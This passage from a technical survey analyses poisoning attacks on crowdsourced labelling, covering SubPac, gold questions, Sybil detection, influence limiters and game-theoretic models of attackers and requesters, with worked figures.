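The soft penalty's good result is harder to explain. Tahmasebian and colleagues say the method does well because it penalises attackers when they form the majority on a disputed item. But under its rule, each member of a majority receives a smaller penalty than each member of the minority. A simpler explanation may be that the method removes the workers with the highest penalties and then counts all remaining votes equally, so a good record earns no extra weight.

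### A white-box attack on all eight

Tahmasebian and colleagues also extended the 2018 optimisation attack to all eight aggregators they tested. In the untargeted version, accuracy fell to zero with a much smaller share of malicious workers than the naive attack needed. The aggregators were about equally vulnerable, though LAA-S did slightly better.

In the targeted version with few attackers, the simple rule reduced accuracy on the targets more than the optimised attack did. The comparison is uneven because the optimised attack had far fewer targets (about 83 product pairs and five tweets). But an attacker who knows everything could always submit the simple rule's labels, so a truly optimal attack would do at least as much damage. If the result holds when both attacks have the same targets, the search missed better attacks.

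In 2020, Tahmasebian and colleagues doubted that optimised attacks were a realistic threat, since they required full knowledge. Tahmasebian reversed that view in a 2021 doctoral dissertation, *Robust Crowdsourcing and Federated Learning under Poisoning Attacks*, after two further experiments. In one, the attackers prepared their labels for Dawid-Skene while the requester used a different aggregator. The attack did about as much damage as one prepared for the aggregator the requester used.

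In the other experiment, the attackers knew the aggregator but saw only some of the honest labels. They did more damage when they saw more labels, but were still quite successful when they saw very few. Tahmasebian suggests that the honest workers were so alike, with accuracies around 0.79, that a few of their labels were enough to guess the truth. The attackers were also numerous, making up 20% of the workers for the products and 30% for the tweets.

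(Partial knowledge was by then a topic in crowd sensing too. Li, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Partially Observable Data Poisoning Attack in Crowdsensing Systems*, applied reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to the problem.)

### Choosing the items and guessing the aggregator

On many platforms, workers choose their own items. Chen and colleagues built this freedom into SubPac, their 2023 attack. It helps a camouflaged attacker skip items on which honest workers agree and look for items on which they disagree.

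SubPac also does without knowledge of the aggregator. It prepares the labels for a substitute, such as Dawid-Skene, in the hope that they will work on whatever the requester really uses. For this purpose, Chen and colleagues wrote several aggregators in one common form, where each label adds points to every possible answer and the highest total wins. A worker who labels a product pair "same" adds the following points:

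| Aggregator | Points for "same" | Points for "different" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted majority voting | the worker's weight | 0 |
| ZenCrowd | ln p | ln(1 − p) |
| Dawid-Skene | ln α | ln(1 − β) |

Dawid-Skene also gives each answer a starting score, the logarithm of its estimated share of all items. For the worker from the first section, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.95, the label "same" lowers the score for "same" by 0.51 points and the score for "different" by 3.00. The difference, 2.48, is the weight calculated in that section.

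With a limited number of labels, the attacker tries to change as many answers as possible while keeping each account's labels close to the answers that the aggregator gave before the attack. Like the 2018 method, the search alternates between running an aggregator and adjusting the labels, but it runs the substitute aggregator and also adjusts the choice of items. Once the choices settle, the search updates a penalty for using each label, raising it if the accounts are over the limit and lowering it if they are under, and then starts again.

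Against Dawid-Skene, SubPac did better than the 2018 attack, the naive attack and random answers on all four data sets.

### Is weighting worse than majority voting?

Chen and colleagues prepared attacks for four substitutes and tried each on eight aggregators. Five malicious accounts each labelled half the items. The next table gives the attack success rate, the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. Each figure is for the most damaging of the four attacks. Two data sets are new here. In one, workers judged which of two events in a text came first (462 items), and in the other, they judged whether one sentence follows from another (800 items).

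| Aggregator | Event order | Entailment | Tweets | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 38% | 33% | 16% | 54% |
| Weighted majority voting | 55% | 50% | 23% | 63% |
| CATD | 56% | 51% | 24% | 58% |
| GLAD | 57% | 59% | 24% | 87% |
| ZenCrowd | 56% | 99% | 13% | 100% |
| Dawid-Skene | 27% | 72% | 14% | 93% |
| KOS | 99% | 28% | 12% | 99% |
| VI-BP | 27% | 81% | 15% | 79% |

The seven rules below the first row all estimate reliability, and they lost more correct answers than majority voting in 21 of the 28 comparisons. Weighted majority voting, CATD and GLAD did worse than majority voting on every data set. Dawid-Skene did better than majority voting on event order and slightly better on the tweets, but much worse on the other two data sets. The claim that weighting makes a requester more vulnerable therefore held in most of these tests, but it isn't a general rule.

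Much depends on what the attacker prepared for.

| Labels prepared for | Requester uses | Event order | Entailment | Tweets | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Majority voting | 38% | 26% | 11% | 54% |
| Majority voting | Dawid-Skene | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 6% |
| Dawid-Skene | Majority voting | 22% | 19% | 9% | 47% |
| Dawid-Skene | Dawid-Skene | 27% | 31% | 14% | 93% |

An attacker who prepares for majority voting has little reason to protect its reliability, and Dawid-Skene almost completely defeats it. Labels prepared for Dawid-Skene work against both rules, and on all four data sets they damage Dawid-Skene more than majority voting. They never failed badly on any aggregator, with worst results of 22% on event order, 19% on entailment, 9% on the tweets and 46% on the products. An attacker who doesn't know the aggregator would therefore do well to prepare for Dawid-Skene,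 which agrees with Tahmasebian's finding. Requesters who expect this are safer with majority voting than with Dawid-Skene.

The figures don't measure the best possible attack on each rule. On the entailment data, labels prepared for Dawid-Skene reversed 31% of its correct answers, while labels prepared for ZenCrowd reversed 72% of them, so the search aimed directly at Dawid-Skene missed a much more damaging attack. Four of the eight aggregators were never used as substitutes, so no attack was prepared specifically for them.

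### Few workers, many labels

The malicious accounts were a small share of the workers, as Chen and colleagues say, but they supplied a much larger share of the labels.

| | Event order | Entailment | Tweets | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious share of workers | 6.2% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Malicious share of labels | 20% | 20% | 11% | 45% |
| Labels per malicious account | 231 | 400 | 500 | about 4,158 |
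| Labels per honest worker | 61 | 49 | 235 | 142 |

On the product pairs, each malicious account labelled 29 times as many items as the average honest worker. Before the attack, plain majority voting gets about 7,455 of these pairs right, so a 54% success rate means about 4,060 reversed answers. That is close to the 4,158 pairs each account labelled. Most likely, all five accounts chose almost the same half of the pairs and outvoted the three honest workers by five to three, which requires no camouflage.

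The accounts could have used their labels more effectively. Four false labels outvote three honest ones, so the same number of labels could have overturned about 5,200 pairs, and more if the accounts had used only two wherever the honest workers were split two to one.

A limit on items per account would make this attack much harder. If no account could label more than 142 pairs, the average for honest accounts, the attacker would need about 147 accounts to supply the same number of labels.

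How much the attacking accounts label also seems to matter a great deal under Dawid-Skene. On the event-order data, five accounts that each labelled up to about 40% of the items reversed less than 6% of the correct answers. When each labelled half, they reversed 27%, although their share of all labels had risen only from 17% to 20%. This jump suggests that Dawid-Skene's answers can change little as the accounts label more, then shift to a different solution. The feedback between its estimates of answers and reliability would allow this.

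The share of labels is also the better measure of an attacker's strength because honest crowds contain bad labels of their own. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) presents evidence that the event-order and entailment data already include spammers. If so, some of the labels that Chen and colleagues counted as honest were nearly worthless, and the attackers faced weaker opposition than the number of labels suggests. The 2023 paper measures its own attacks by labels, adding colluding accounts until they supply half of the total. Those accounts agree on a random answer to each item, so they test collusion but not camouflage.

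### Ten gold questions

Chen and colleagues also ran SubPac against the ten-question test that had exposed the 2018 attack, using two accounts that labelled only as many items as the average honest worker. They report that SubPac's accounts appeared more reliable than the honest workers on average, but their figures show this on only two of the four data sets.

| Average score on the gold questions | Event order | Entailment | Tweets | Products |
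|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubPac's accounts | 75% | 74% | 87% | 91% |
| Honest workers | 84% | 84% | 80% | 79% |

The SubPac accounts did score far better than those of the 2018 attack, and the nine-point gap between them and honest workers is hard to detect with ten questions. If a requester on the event-order data rejected anyone with fewer than seven correct answers out of ten, an honest worker with 84% accuracy would pass about 94% of the time, and a SubPac account with 75% accuracy would pass about 79% of the time.

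### Thirty percent of the honest labels

All the large success rates above come from attackers who saw every honest label. SubPac had much lower success rates in the previous section's partial-knowledge test, where the attacker saw the honest labels on only 30% of the items. That test used five malicious accounts on each of the first three data sets and one on the product data set.

| | Event order | Entailment | Tweets | Products |
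|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubPac | 1.84% | 1.39% | 0.16% | 0.30% |
| The 2018 attack | 0.08% | 0.31% | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| Naive attack | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0% | 0.20% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that SubPac did several times better than the 2018 attack, but it changed only about eight answers on event order, at most eleven on entailment, one or two on tweets and about 22 on product pairs. An attacker with full knowledge, using labels prepared for Dawid-Skene and accounts that each labelled half the items, had reversed 27%, 28% and 12% of weighted majority voting's correct answers on the first three data sets.

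The attackers knew less than before, supplied fewer labels, and could no longer choose which items to label. Each account had to label 30% of the items and could see exactly 30%, so it had to label every item it could see, including those on which the honest workers agreed.

These results look much less alarming than those in Tahmasebian's dissertation, where attackers with a very limited view still did serious damage. The difference is most likely due to the number of attackers, who made up 20% to 30% of the workers in Tahmasebian's experiment, while five accounts made up 3% to 6% in the first three data sets here. Neither experiment tested a small group of attackers with a few specific targets, who would need the honest labels for only those items.

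## Hidden test questions and workers who are honest only on some items

The requester already knows the answers to gold questions, so Sybil accounts can't make a false answer to one count as correct, however many accounts there are. In the earlier example, one account flipped five items and still ended with a perfect record. If one of those items had been a gold question, the account's record would have included an error.

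### How requesters make and score them

Experts usually supply the answers to gold questions. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) lists the requirements for a good set of these questions. The set should be small because experts are expensive. Workers should rarely see the same question twice. Each question should have one unambiguous answer and look like the ordinary items, and the correct answers should be spread evenly across the options. A small set makes the other requirements harder to meet.

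On Figure Eight, a crowdsourcing platform formerly called CrowdFlower, new workers by default took a quiz of ten gold questions. They then received pages of ten questions, each page including one gold question. The platform trusted workers who had answered at least four gold questions and got at least 70% right. Testing throughout the job matters because a quiz at the start cannot detect a worker who becomes careless or dishonest later. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* found that combining a test at the start with regular tests kept quality higher than using either alone.

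### How many gold questions catch a liar?

Suppose a worker lies on a random share c of the items, gets everything else right, and cannot distinguish g gold questions from the rest. The chance of passing all of them is

(1 − c)^g.

With ten gold questions, the chances of passing are as follows.

| Share of lies | All ten right | At least seven right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 60% | 99.9% |
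| 10% | 35% | 99% |
| 20% | 11% | 88% |
| 30% | 3% | 65% |

A requester needs 59 gold questions to have a 95% chance of catching at least one wrong answer from a worker who lies on 5% of the items, and 299 if the worker lies on 1%. Honest workers in the product-pair data labelled an average of 142 items each, so a 299-question test would be about twice as long as the work itself.

Missing a hidden test question is also weak evidence that a worker is lying. An honest worker who is right 90% of the time is as likely to miss one as the liar in the 10% row, so a rule that requires ten correct answers out of ten would reject 65% of such honest workers.

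The requester therefore has to compare error rates, which takes far more questions. If an attacker makes as many honest mistakes as everyone else and also lies on 5% of the items, the attacker's accuracy falls from 90% to 85.5%. Telling the two apart, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, takes about 570 gold questions per worker. If the attacker lies on only 1% of the items, the number of gold questions rises to about 12,500 per worker.

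### Targets that no gold question resembles

These figures assume that a worker lies at random, but a camouflaged attacker chooses which items to lie about. If s is the chance that the attacker would lie on a given gold question, the chance of passing all g gold questions is (1 − s)^g. Suppose an attacker wants false matches only for products of one brand. If no gold question includes that brand, s is zero and the attacker always passes, however many gold questions there are.

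Gold questions need unambiguous answers, so they are less likely to include the items an attacker targets. The optimised attacks of Miao and colleagues, for example, mostly targeted items on which honest workers disagreed. The need for unambiguous answers may also help explain why SubPac's accounts scored so well on their gold test.

Many recent annotation projects use attention checks, which tell the worker which answer to select. These checks are even easier for a camouflaged attacker to pass, because an attacker who reads the question knows it is a test.

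- *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) put three such checks in each set of 30 posts and excluded the annotations of anyone who failed two.
- *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used about ten checks per 100 items in its qualification test and three per 100 in the main round. One annotator passed the qualification checks but barely agreed with the others on one of the two questions asked about each comment.
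- In the project described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preferences between model outputs, 9.4% of the training tasks were attention tests. Groups of 500 annotators could start the main work only after passing at least 85% of their tests. The project removed more than 350 annotators for failing multiple quality or performance checks.

These checks identify people who don't read the questions, but they cannot establish that a person gave the answers. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed a simple, visible check that two language models, Gemma3 and o3-mini, both passed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) therefore took precautions against AI-assisted answers in addition to its attention checks.

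Gold questions seem to be more informative when they look like ordinary items. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose the safer of two responses in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions. For half the participants, those two pairs looked like the others. For the other half, they came with an instruction to pick a particular response.

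| Accuracy on the other seven pairs | Passed both tests | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The wider gap suggests that ordinary-looking gold questions are better at identifying careful annotators, though a four-point difference is weak evidence with 45 people in each group. The experiment did not include anyone who was careful on most pairs and dishonest on a few.

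### Workers who recognise the gold

Colluding workers can also identify gold questions by pooling records of the questions they have seen, as Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) showed in *All That Glitters Is Gold*. A requester shows a small set of gold questions to many workers, so those questions recur more often than ordinary items. Generating slightly different versions of a gold question does not necessarily prevent this, because the system that pools the records can group near-copies together.

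In their 2020 paper, Checco and colleagues modelled a job with 100 gold questions and 2,000 ordinary items, each labelled three times. They estimated that after 50 workers had taken part, the chance of recognising a gold question was above 99.9%. That seems high if recognition requires certainty, because only about 81% of the gold questions would by then have appeared more than three times, which no ordinary item can do. But colluding workers can also act on a strong suspicion that a question is gold.

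Checco and colleagues also simulated the attack on the logs of two real jobs, in which workers had classified sentences from political texts. The first job had 336 workers and 2,700 questions, 12.4% of them gold. The second had 230 workers and 13,371 questions, 4.3% of them gold. In the simulation, every worker colluded and spent time only on questions that the system flagged as gold. They answered at random on gold questions that it missed.

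Average accuracy on the gold questions stayed above the 70% pass mark in both jobs. In the first, the workers needed a fifth of the original time when the simulation used fewer gold questions or fewer labels per ordinary item. In the second, they took about half as long per page once the system had gathered enough data, and their accuracy fell by 4%. The requester would have seen acceptable scores even though the workers gave most of the ordinary items no real attention.

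Full collusion is an extreme assumption. If only 10% of the workers colluded, they would finish with about as much information as the full group had after a tenth of the job. Checco and colleagues expect these workers to save negligible time.

Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. In an experiment with 244 workers from 46 countries, Checco and colleagues openly provided a tool that marked gold questions in a set of product reviews. When the tool marked every gold question correctly, average accuracy per page rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, and the time per page did not change significantly. The workers spent longer on the marked questions but did not neglect the others. When the tool missed a third of the gold questions and marked another third with low confidence, the results were indistinguishable from those without the tool.

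These workers knew that the requester had supplied the tool, and they had no reason to corrupt the data. Recognising the gold questions would be much more useful to a malicious worker. If the requester calculates reliability from gold questions alone, the worker could earn a high weight by answering them correctly and lie on everything else. If agreement with other workers also counts, the worker would still need to agree with them on some of the remaining items to appear reliable.

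Checco and colleagues considered several countermeasures:

- Raising the share of gold from 4.4% to 12.4% makes recognition slower, but they estimate that it would add 54% to the cost of the job.
- Always showing the least-used gold question first made no significant difference in simulation.
- Keeping the same workers for longer reduces repetition, because fewer newcomers take the opening quiz.
- Comparing the time spent on gold and ordinary questions might expose colluders, but it could also penalise honest workers who slow down when they recognise a test.

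### Fresh gold and gold from likely targets

Using each gold question only once would prevent workers from recognising it by repetition, but would require very many questions. In the job with 2,000 items and three labels on each, a worker who completes the quiz and three pages labels 27 ordinary items and 13 gold questions. If every worker does this, the job needs about 222 workers and 2,900 gold questions. An expert with time to answer 2,900 questions could label all 2,000 items instead. Automatically generated questions would take less work to produce, provided that they differ enough from one another and still resemble the real items.

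Fresh gold questions also don't detect attacks on items that no gold question resembles. To catch a selective attacker, the requester has to increase s by choosing gold questions from the items that somebody might want to corrupt. Suppose half the gold questions concern the brand in the earlier example, and the attacker lies about all of that brand's products. The attacker then has a 97% chance of missing at least one of five gold questions, even if the brand accounts for only 1% of the job. If the attacker lies about only one in ten of those products, s falls to 5%, and the requester again needs 59 gold questions for a 95% chance of at least one miss.

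The requester must guess which items an attacker will target in order to write gold questions about them. A company labelling medical images or checking products for safety may know which mistakes would most benefit someone else, but many requesters would not. An attacker who anticipates the requester's choice may also move to other targets, so the best number and type of gold questions depends on how the attacker responds.

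### Expert checks after collection

A requester can instead wait until all the labels are in and then ask an expert to relabel some of the items. Workers cannot recognise these tests because the requester has not yet chosen them when the workers answer. The expert's checks are most useful on items where a mistake would do serious harm or where the workers' labels conflict.

In the earlier example, one account flipped the answers to five of 100 items against five honest workers who were 70% accurate. On all five targets, the final weighted answer contradicts a clear majority of the six workers. The same should happen on about three other items, where the account is right and most of the honest workers are wrong. An expert who relabels these eight or so items would find all five false answers and see that the same account decided each one. Eight items chosen at random would have a 35% chance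 of including at least one target.

Comparing majority voting with a weighted vote works here because the attacker was outnumbered. When five SubPac accounts outvote three honest workers, both rules can return the same false answer, so the comparison doesn't expose it. The requester could still send every item with a divided vote to an expert, but on a hard job that may be a large share of the items. Choosing items by how much harm a mistake would do doesn't depend on the votes, so it can also catch false answers that have majority support.

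### Testing Sybil accounts as a group

If several accounts copy one another, the requester can pool their answers to the gold questions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, built a system that groups workers who give similar answers and then tests each group.

For each pair of workers, the system takes the share of common items on which they agree and subtracts the share on which they disagree. It multiplies the result by a factor that increases with the number n of common items:

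2 / (1 + 1.3⁻ⁿ) − 1.

The factor is 0.13 for one common item, 0.37 for three and 0.86 for ten, so a few coincidences have little effect. The system then merges the most similar workers into groups until the remaining similarities fall below a threshold. A group passes a gold question if most of its members' answers are right. In the experiments, the system used ten gold questions and rejected groups that passed fewer than 60% or 70% of those they answered, depending on the data set.

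In simulations with two answer options, where 60% of the workers were Sybil accounts, the system raised the accuracy of the aggregated answers from 51% to 85%. Yuan and colleagues also got encouraging results on a live platform, though from only one small job, with 300 questions and 12 workers. The system identified an attack on the job and found all the Sybil accounts, but about one in seven of the workers it flagged was honest (a precision of 85.7%).

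The simulated Sybil accounts copied one another, with some random noise, and picked answers without regard to the truth. Yuan and colleagues explicitly leave strategic Sybil attacks out of scope. Under their similarity measure, two honest workers who are each right on 85% of yes/no items have an expected similarity of 0.49, before the factor for common items. A camouflaged account that is right on 95% has an expected similarity of 0.63 to each of them, so the system would probably put it in the honest group, which would pass the gold questions.

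### When the answer is a matter of preference

An annotator who compares two language model outputs may disagree with an expert without either being wrong. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first of two responses. Two careful people chosen at random then agree 58% of the time, while someone who flips a coin agrees with another person 50% of the time. An annotator who reverses their real preference on 5% of such pairs would lower their expected agreement with another careful person from 58% to 57.2%.

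*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many randomly chosen comparisons an expert must check to tell careful annotators from careless ones. On three of four preference data sets, the expert would have to check 100 to 500 comparisons per annotator, even under optimistic assumptions. The fourth required far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. For an annotator who makes 1,000 comparisons a week, a weekly check could mean re-examining several hundred of them.

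One alternative to hidden test questions is to show annotators some pairs twice. Careful annotators should usually repeat their choice, while those who guess will do so only half the time. This requires neither an expert nor a correct answer, and in its proponents' analysis it often needed fewer checks. But it assumes that bad annotators are careless rather than malicious. An annotator who always favours responses that praise one company would pass, because their choices would be consistent.

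Gold questions still work for preferences when nearly everyone would choose the same response. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to select pairs of responses like this, and suggest having experts filter the selection. For the 10% of pairs where the model was most certain, its choice matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time on most of the six data sets tested. This could make new gold questions much cheaper, but a selective attacker can answer those obvious pairs honestly and lie about the closer ones.

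Requesters can make gold questions from the items attackers are likely to target if written guidelines settle the answer, for instance by ruling out responses that help with a crime. Experts can also relabel disputed pairs, but on a question of taste they only add another opinion. The group test by Yuan and colleagues covers only questions with one correct answer. If an annotator consistently prefers responses that favour a political party, none of these methods can show whether the preference is sincere.

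## Game models of attacker and aggregator

Suppose a requester gives every worker nine gold questions and discards all the labels of anyone who gets one wrong. A worker who lies on half the items passes about 0.2% of the time, while one who lies on a tenth passes 39% of the time. A trial against the heavier liar would make the rule look almost perfect, but anyone who knew the rule could lie less often. A trial of a single attack is just as uninformative, because the requester can change the rule once the attack is known.

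Repeated data collection gives both sides more chances to adjust. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (2024) considers collectors who trim suspicious data in every round, and argues that a static defence is insufficient because attackers can adapt between rounds. Game theory accounts for this by finding each side's best choice given how the other will respond.

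In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to an action x, knowing how the follower will respond. The follower observes x and picks the response w that minimises its own loss f(x, w). *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) gives this definition and traces the idea to Stackelberg's 1934 work in economics. In the bilevel attacks of Miao and colleagues, the attacker is the leader and the aggregator is the follower. When judging a defence, it is more cautious to treat the requester as the leader and the attacker as the follower.

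If the attacker's gain always equals the requester's loss, the game is zero-sum. The requester's best commitment is then the minimax solution, the defence d that minimises

max over all attacks a of D(d, a),

where D is the expected damage. No attack can do more damage than this minimum value, whatever the attacker's motives.

### An audit game with gold questions

The nine-question rule makes a simple game. The requester commits to g gold questions. The attacker sees g, labels N items and lies on a random share c of them. Any miss on a gold question voids all the attacker's labels, and otherwise every lie corrupts an item. The expected damage is

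D = Nc(1 − c)^g.

Lying more often corrupts more items but lowers the attacker's chance of passing. The derivative of D with respect to c is N(1 − c)^(g − 1) × (1 − (g + 1)c), which is zero at the attacker's best response, c = 1/(g + 1). For N = 100, this gives the following results.

| Gold questions | Best share of lies | Chance of passing | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 41% | 8.2 items |
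| 9 | 10% | 39% | 3.9 items |
| 19 | 5% | 38% | 1.9 items |
| 49 | 2% | 37% | 0.7 items |

When the requester adds gold questions, the attacker responds by lying less. This reduces the damage but hardly changes the attacker's chance of passing. With g gold questions, the damage is roughly N/(2.7(g + 1)), so halving it takes about twice as many gold questions.

The requester also has to pay for the gold questions. If a corrupted item costs as much as ten of them, the combined cost of gold questions and expected damage is lowest at 19 gold questions. The best number grows only with the square root of the cost of a corrupted item, so if that cost were four times as high, the requester should use about twice as many gold questions.

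This game's most serious omission is honest mistakes. With 19 gold questions, the rule would reject about 86% of honest workers who are right 90% of the time. If the requester instead accepts seven right answers out of ten gold questions, as Figure Eight did, nearly all of these workers pass. But the attacker's best response is then to lie on about 28% of the items, and the expected damage is almost 20 items in 100, compared with 3.5 if the requester allowed no misses on the ten questions.

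The game also leaves out the other workers' votes, which would outvote some of the lies, and it gives the attacker only one account. Its most important limitation for camouflage is that it assumes the attacker lies at random, whereas an attacker whose targets don't resemble any gold question always passes.

### Influence that a rater has to earn

Resnick and Sami designed the influence limiter for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict how much somebody will like a film or a book. The limiter gives new accounts almost no influence and lets them earn more. Resnick and Sami proposed it in 2007 and summarised it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008).

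The recommender moves first by fixing its rules. Raters, including an attacker with up to n accounts, then rate each item one after another. The person who receives the recommendation may rate the item later. The attacker's payoff is the increase in the prediction error.

Whenever a rater changes a prediction, the system uses the recipient's later rating to measure how much the change helped or hurt. On the next item, the rater can do no more harm than the total good it has done so far, plus a small allowance of c/n. One account can therefore do at most c/n of net damage, and n accounts together can do at most c, regardless of how many raters are honest.

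This also limits honest raters. Suppose c is 1 and n is 100, so that a newcomer's allowance is 0.01. The prediction is the probability that the recipient likes the item, and the error is the squared distance from the outcome (1 for like, 0 for dislike). The current prediction is 0.5, and the newcomer's rating would justify 0.9. If the system moved to 0.9 and the recipient disliked the item, the error would rise from 0.25 to 0.81. That increase of 0.56 exceeds the newcomer's allowance, so the system moves the prediction only to 0.51. If the newcomer is right, the error falls by about 0.01, which doubles the newcomer's influence. A rater who is right every time needs seven such ratings before the system accepts a full move to 0.9.

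With n at 10,000, the same rater needs 14 useful ratings. The number only doubles when the attacker has 100 times as many accounts, because the rater's influence starts lower but still roughly doubles with each useful rating. The same idea underlies Resnick and Sami's general result that the information discarded from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c).

They also proved that any system with the same guarantee must discard about that much in the worst case. An account that guesses at random can look well informed for a while, so a system that limits lucky guessers must also limit real experts until they have rated many items. No useful recommender can therefore withstand an unlimited number of accounts, because it would have to ignore everyone.

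A rater who wants as much influence as possible does best to rate honestly, but a camouflaged attacker wants influence only to use it on chosen items. An account that has improved predictions by a total of 0.56 can use all of that to raise the prediction for one bad item from 0.5 to 0.9. The net damage is zero, but the attacker has still promoted the item. Resnick and Sami accept this deliberately. A fixed limit on influence over each item would prevent it, but would also ignore more of what informed raters know.

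The guarantee also covers only the immediate change in a prediction, so an attacker might submit a rating that distorts predictions later, after other ratings arrive. It also depends on the recipient's later verdict, and a crowdsourcing requester has a substitute for that verdict only on gold questions.

A later protocol, described in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, gives a similar guarantee for a community whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The worst-case cost per user grows more slowly than the number of interactions, however many users there are. The guarantee holds simultaneously for several groups of honest users with incompatible tastes. Like the earlier guarantee, it limits the total cost, not the cost of any one interaction.

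### One honest expert and one malicious expert

Many online learning algorithms give every expert the same initial weight and reduce it after each mistake. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) analyses a forecaster who uses such an algorithm with two experts. One is honest and is right with probability μ, while the other is malicious and knows every true outcome.

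In each round, the malicious expert decides whether to lie, and the forecaster predicts the weighted average of the two experts' answers, which are each 0 or 1. The true outcome then becomes known. The forecaster multiplies the weight of any expert who was wrong by a fixed factor ε, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The distance between the prediction and the outcome is the forecaster's loss and the malicious expert's gain.

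If the malicious expert has to plan all its lies before the first round, the forecaster's long-run average loss is at most 1 − μ, the same as from following the honest expert alone. If it can adapt to earlier rounds, it can raise the average above 1 − μ, but never above 1 − μ².

A malicious expert can use a simple strategy to increase the forecaster's loss. Let μ be 0.8 and ε be 0.5, and start both experts at a weight of 1/2. The malicious expert lies whenever its weight is 1/2. If the honest expert is right, the malicious expert's weight drops to 1/3. It then tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which restores its weight to 1/2, and lies again. In the long run it lies in 20% of the rounds, and the forecaster's average loss is 0.227 per round, compared with 0.2 from the honest expert alone. The theoretical ceiling on this loss is 0.36.

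This is the on-off attack from reputation systems, with the honest expert's mistakes giving the attacker a way back. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that the forecaster can defeat it over time by reducing the penalty for mistakes as the game goes on. In round t, the adaptive algorithm multiplies a wrong expert's weight by e^(−η), where η = √(8 ln 2 / t). The factor is 0.09 in the first round, 0.79 in the hundredth and 0.98 in the ten-thousandth. Whatever the malicious expert does, the expected loss over N rounds is at most

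(1 − μ)N + 2√((N/2) ln 2) + √((ln 2)/8).

For μ = 0.8, this guarantee allows an extra loss of about 37 over 1,000 rounds, which is more than the 27 that the simple strategy causes under the fixed penalty. Over a million rounds, however, the guarantee limits the adaptive forecaster's extra loss to about 1,200, while the simple strategy adds about 27,000 to the fixed-penalty forecaster's loss.

In the long run, no forecaster who only averages the two experts can do better. A malicious expert who always lies ensures that both experts are wrong whenever the honest one is, so the average loss is at least 1 − μ. (A rule with negative weights could learn to reverse a constant liar's answers, but this forecaster can't.)

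The game came from *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020), which notes that the learning system follows a fixed rule rather than acting strategically, while the attacker optimises. The adaptive rule suits a forecaster who must commit first and cares about the average.

Both the adaptive rule and the fixed one give little protection to a single important round. If the malicious expert tells the truth for 25 rounds and the honest one makes five evenly spread mistakes, the malicious expert ends up with about 98% of the weight under the adaptive rule and 97% under the fixed one, and can then decide the next answer almost alone.

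### Platforms as leaders

In crowdsensing, workers submit measurements from their phones or other devices. Many Stackelberg models of these platforms are about pay. *Incentive Mechanisms for Participatory Sensing* (2015), a survey, describes one in which the platform announces a total reward and each participant then decides how long to collect data. This game has exactly one equilibrium. In *A Secure Mobile Crowdsensing Game with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the server announces a payment for each level of accuracy, and users choose how much effort to put in. Some users fake readings to save effort or protect their privacy. *Theseus* (2017) designs payments for a platform that combines the data by truth discovery.

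These models can show how to discourage laziness, because a lazy worker wants the payment. They are much less useful against an attacker who gains more from a false answer than the platform would ever pay for a true one. The 2015 survey calls the absence of malicious participants a major limitation of this approach.

*Adversarial Task Allocation* (Hajaj and Vorobeychik, 2017) models sabotage as a zero-sum game between a requester and an attacker. The requester knows each worker's accuracy and divides the items among the workers. The attacker then disables one worker or replaces that worker's labels with wrong ones, and the requester loses the value of all that worker's items.

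The requester would do best to give every item to the most accurate worker if there were no attacker, but an attacker would target that worker and the requester would lose everything. If all items are equally valuable, the best solution uses the k most accurate workers, for some k, and gives each a share inversely proportional to accuracy, so that the attacker gains the same from any of them. For 100 items and five workers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the formulas give the first four about 20, 23, 26 and 31 items, with the fewest going to the most accurate worker. The requester can then expect about 55 correct answers after the attack, compared with 90 if there were no attacker and the best worker did everything.

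In the experiments by Hajaj and Vorobeychik, the requester gained little by randomising the assignment and hiding the outcome, and the gain shrank as the number of items grew. The example suggests that this is because only each worker's average share of the items matters, and a fixed division can match those shares except for rounding. With the whole numbers above, the requester keeps 54.6 expected correct answers, compared with 55.0 under the best random assignment.

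In this model, an outside attacker targets a worker whose accuracy the requester already knows. The solution assigns only one worker to each item, because the budget covers one label per item and giving one item a second label would leave another with none. The solution therefore doesn't address outvoting, but it does support limiting the number of items per account, which would also hinder SubPac.

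Other models constrain the attacker. In *A game-theoretic approach for high-assurance of data trustworthiness in sensor networks*, the attacker has a limited budget in each round, and the defender protects enough sensors to keep the accepted value close to the true one. In *Game of Coding* (2024), a data collector moves first, and an adversary responds with any distribution of errors. The adversary gains both from larger errors and from a higher chance that the collector accepts the data, so the collector has some leverage because it can reject data when the errors are too large.

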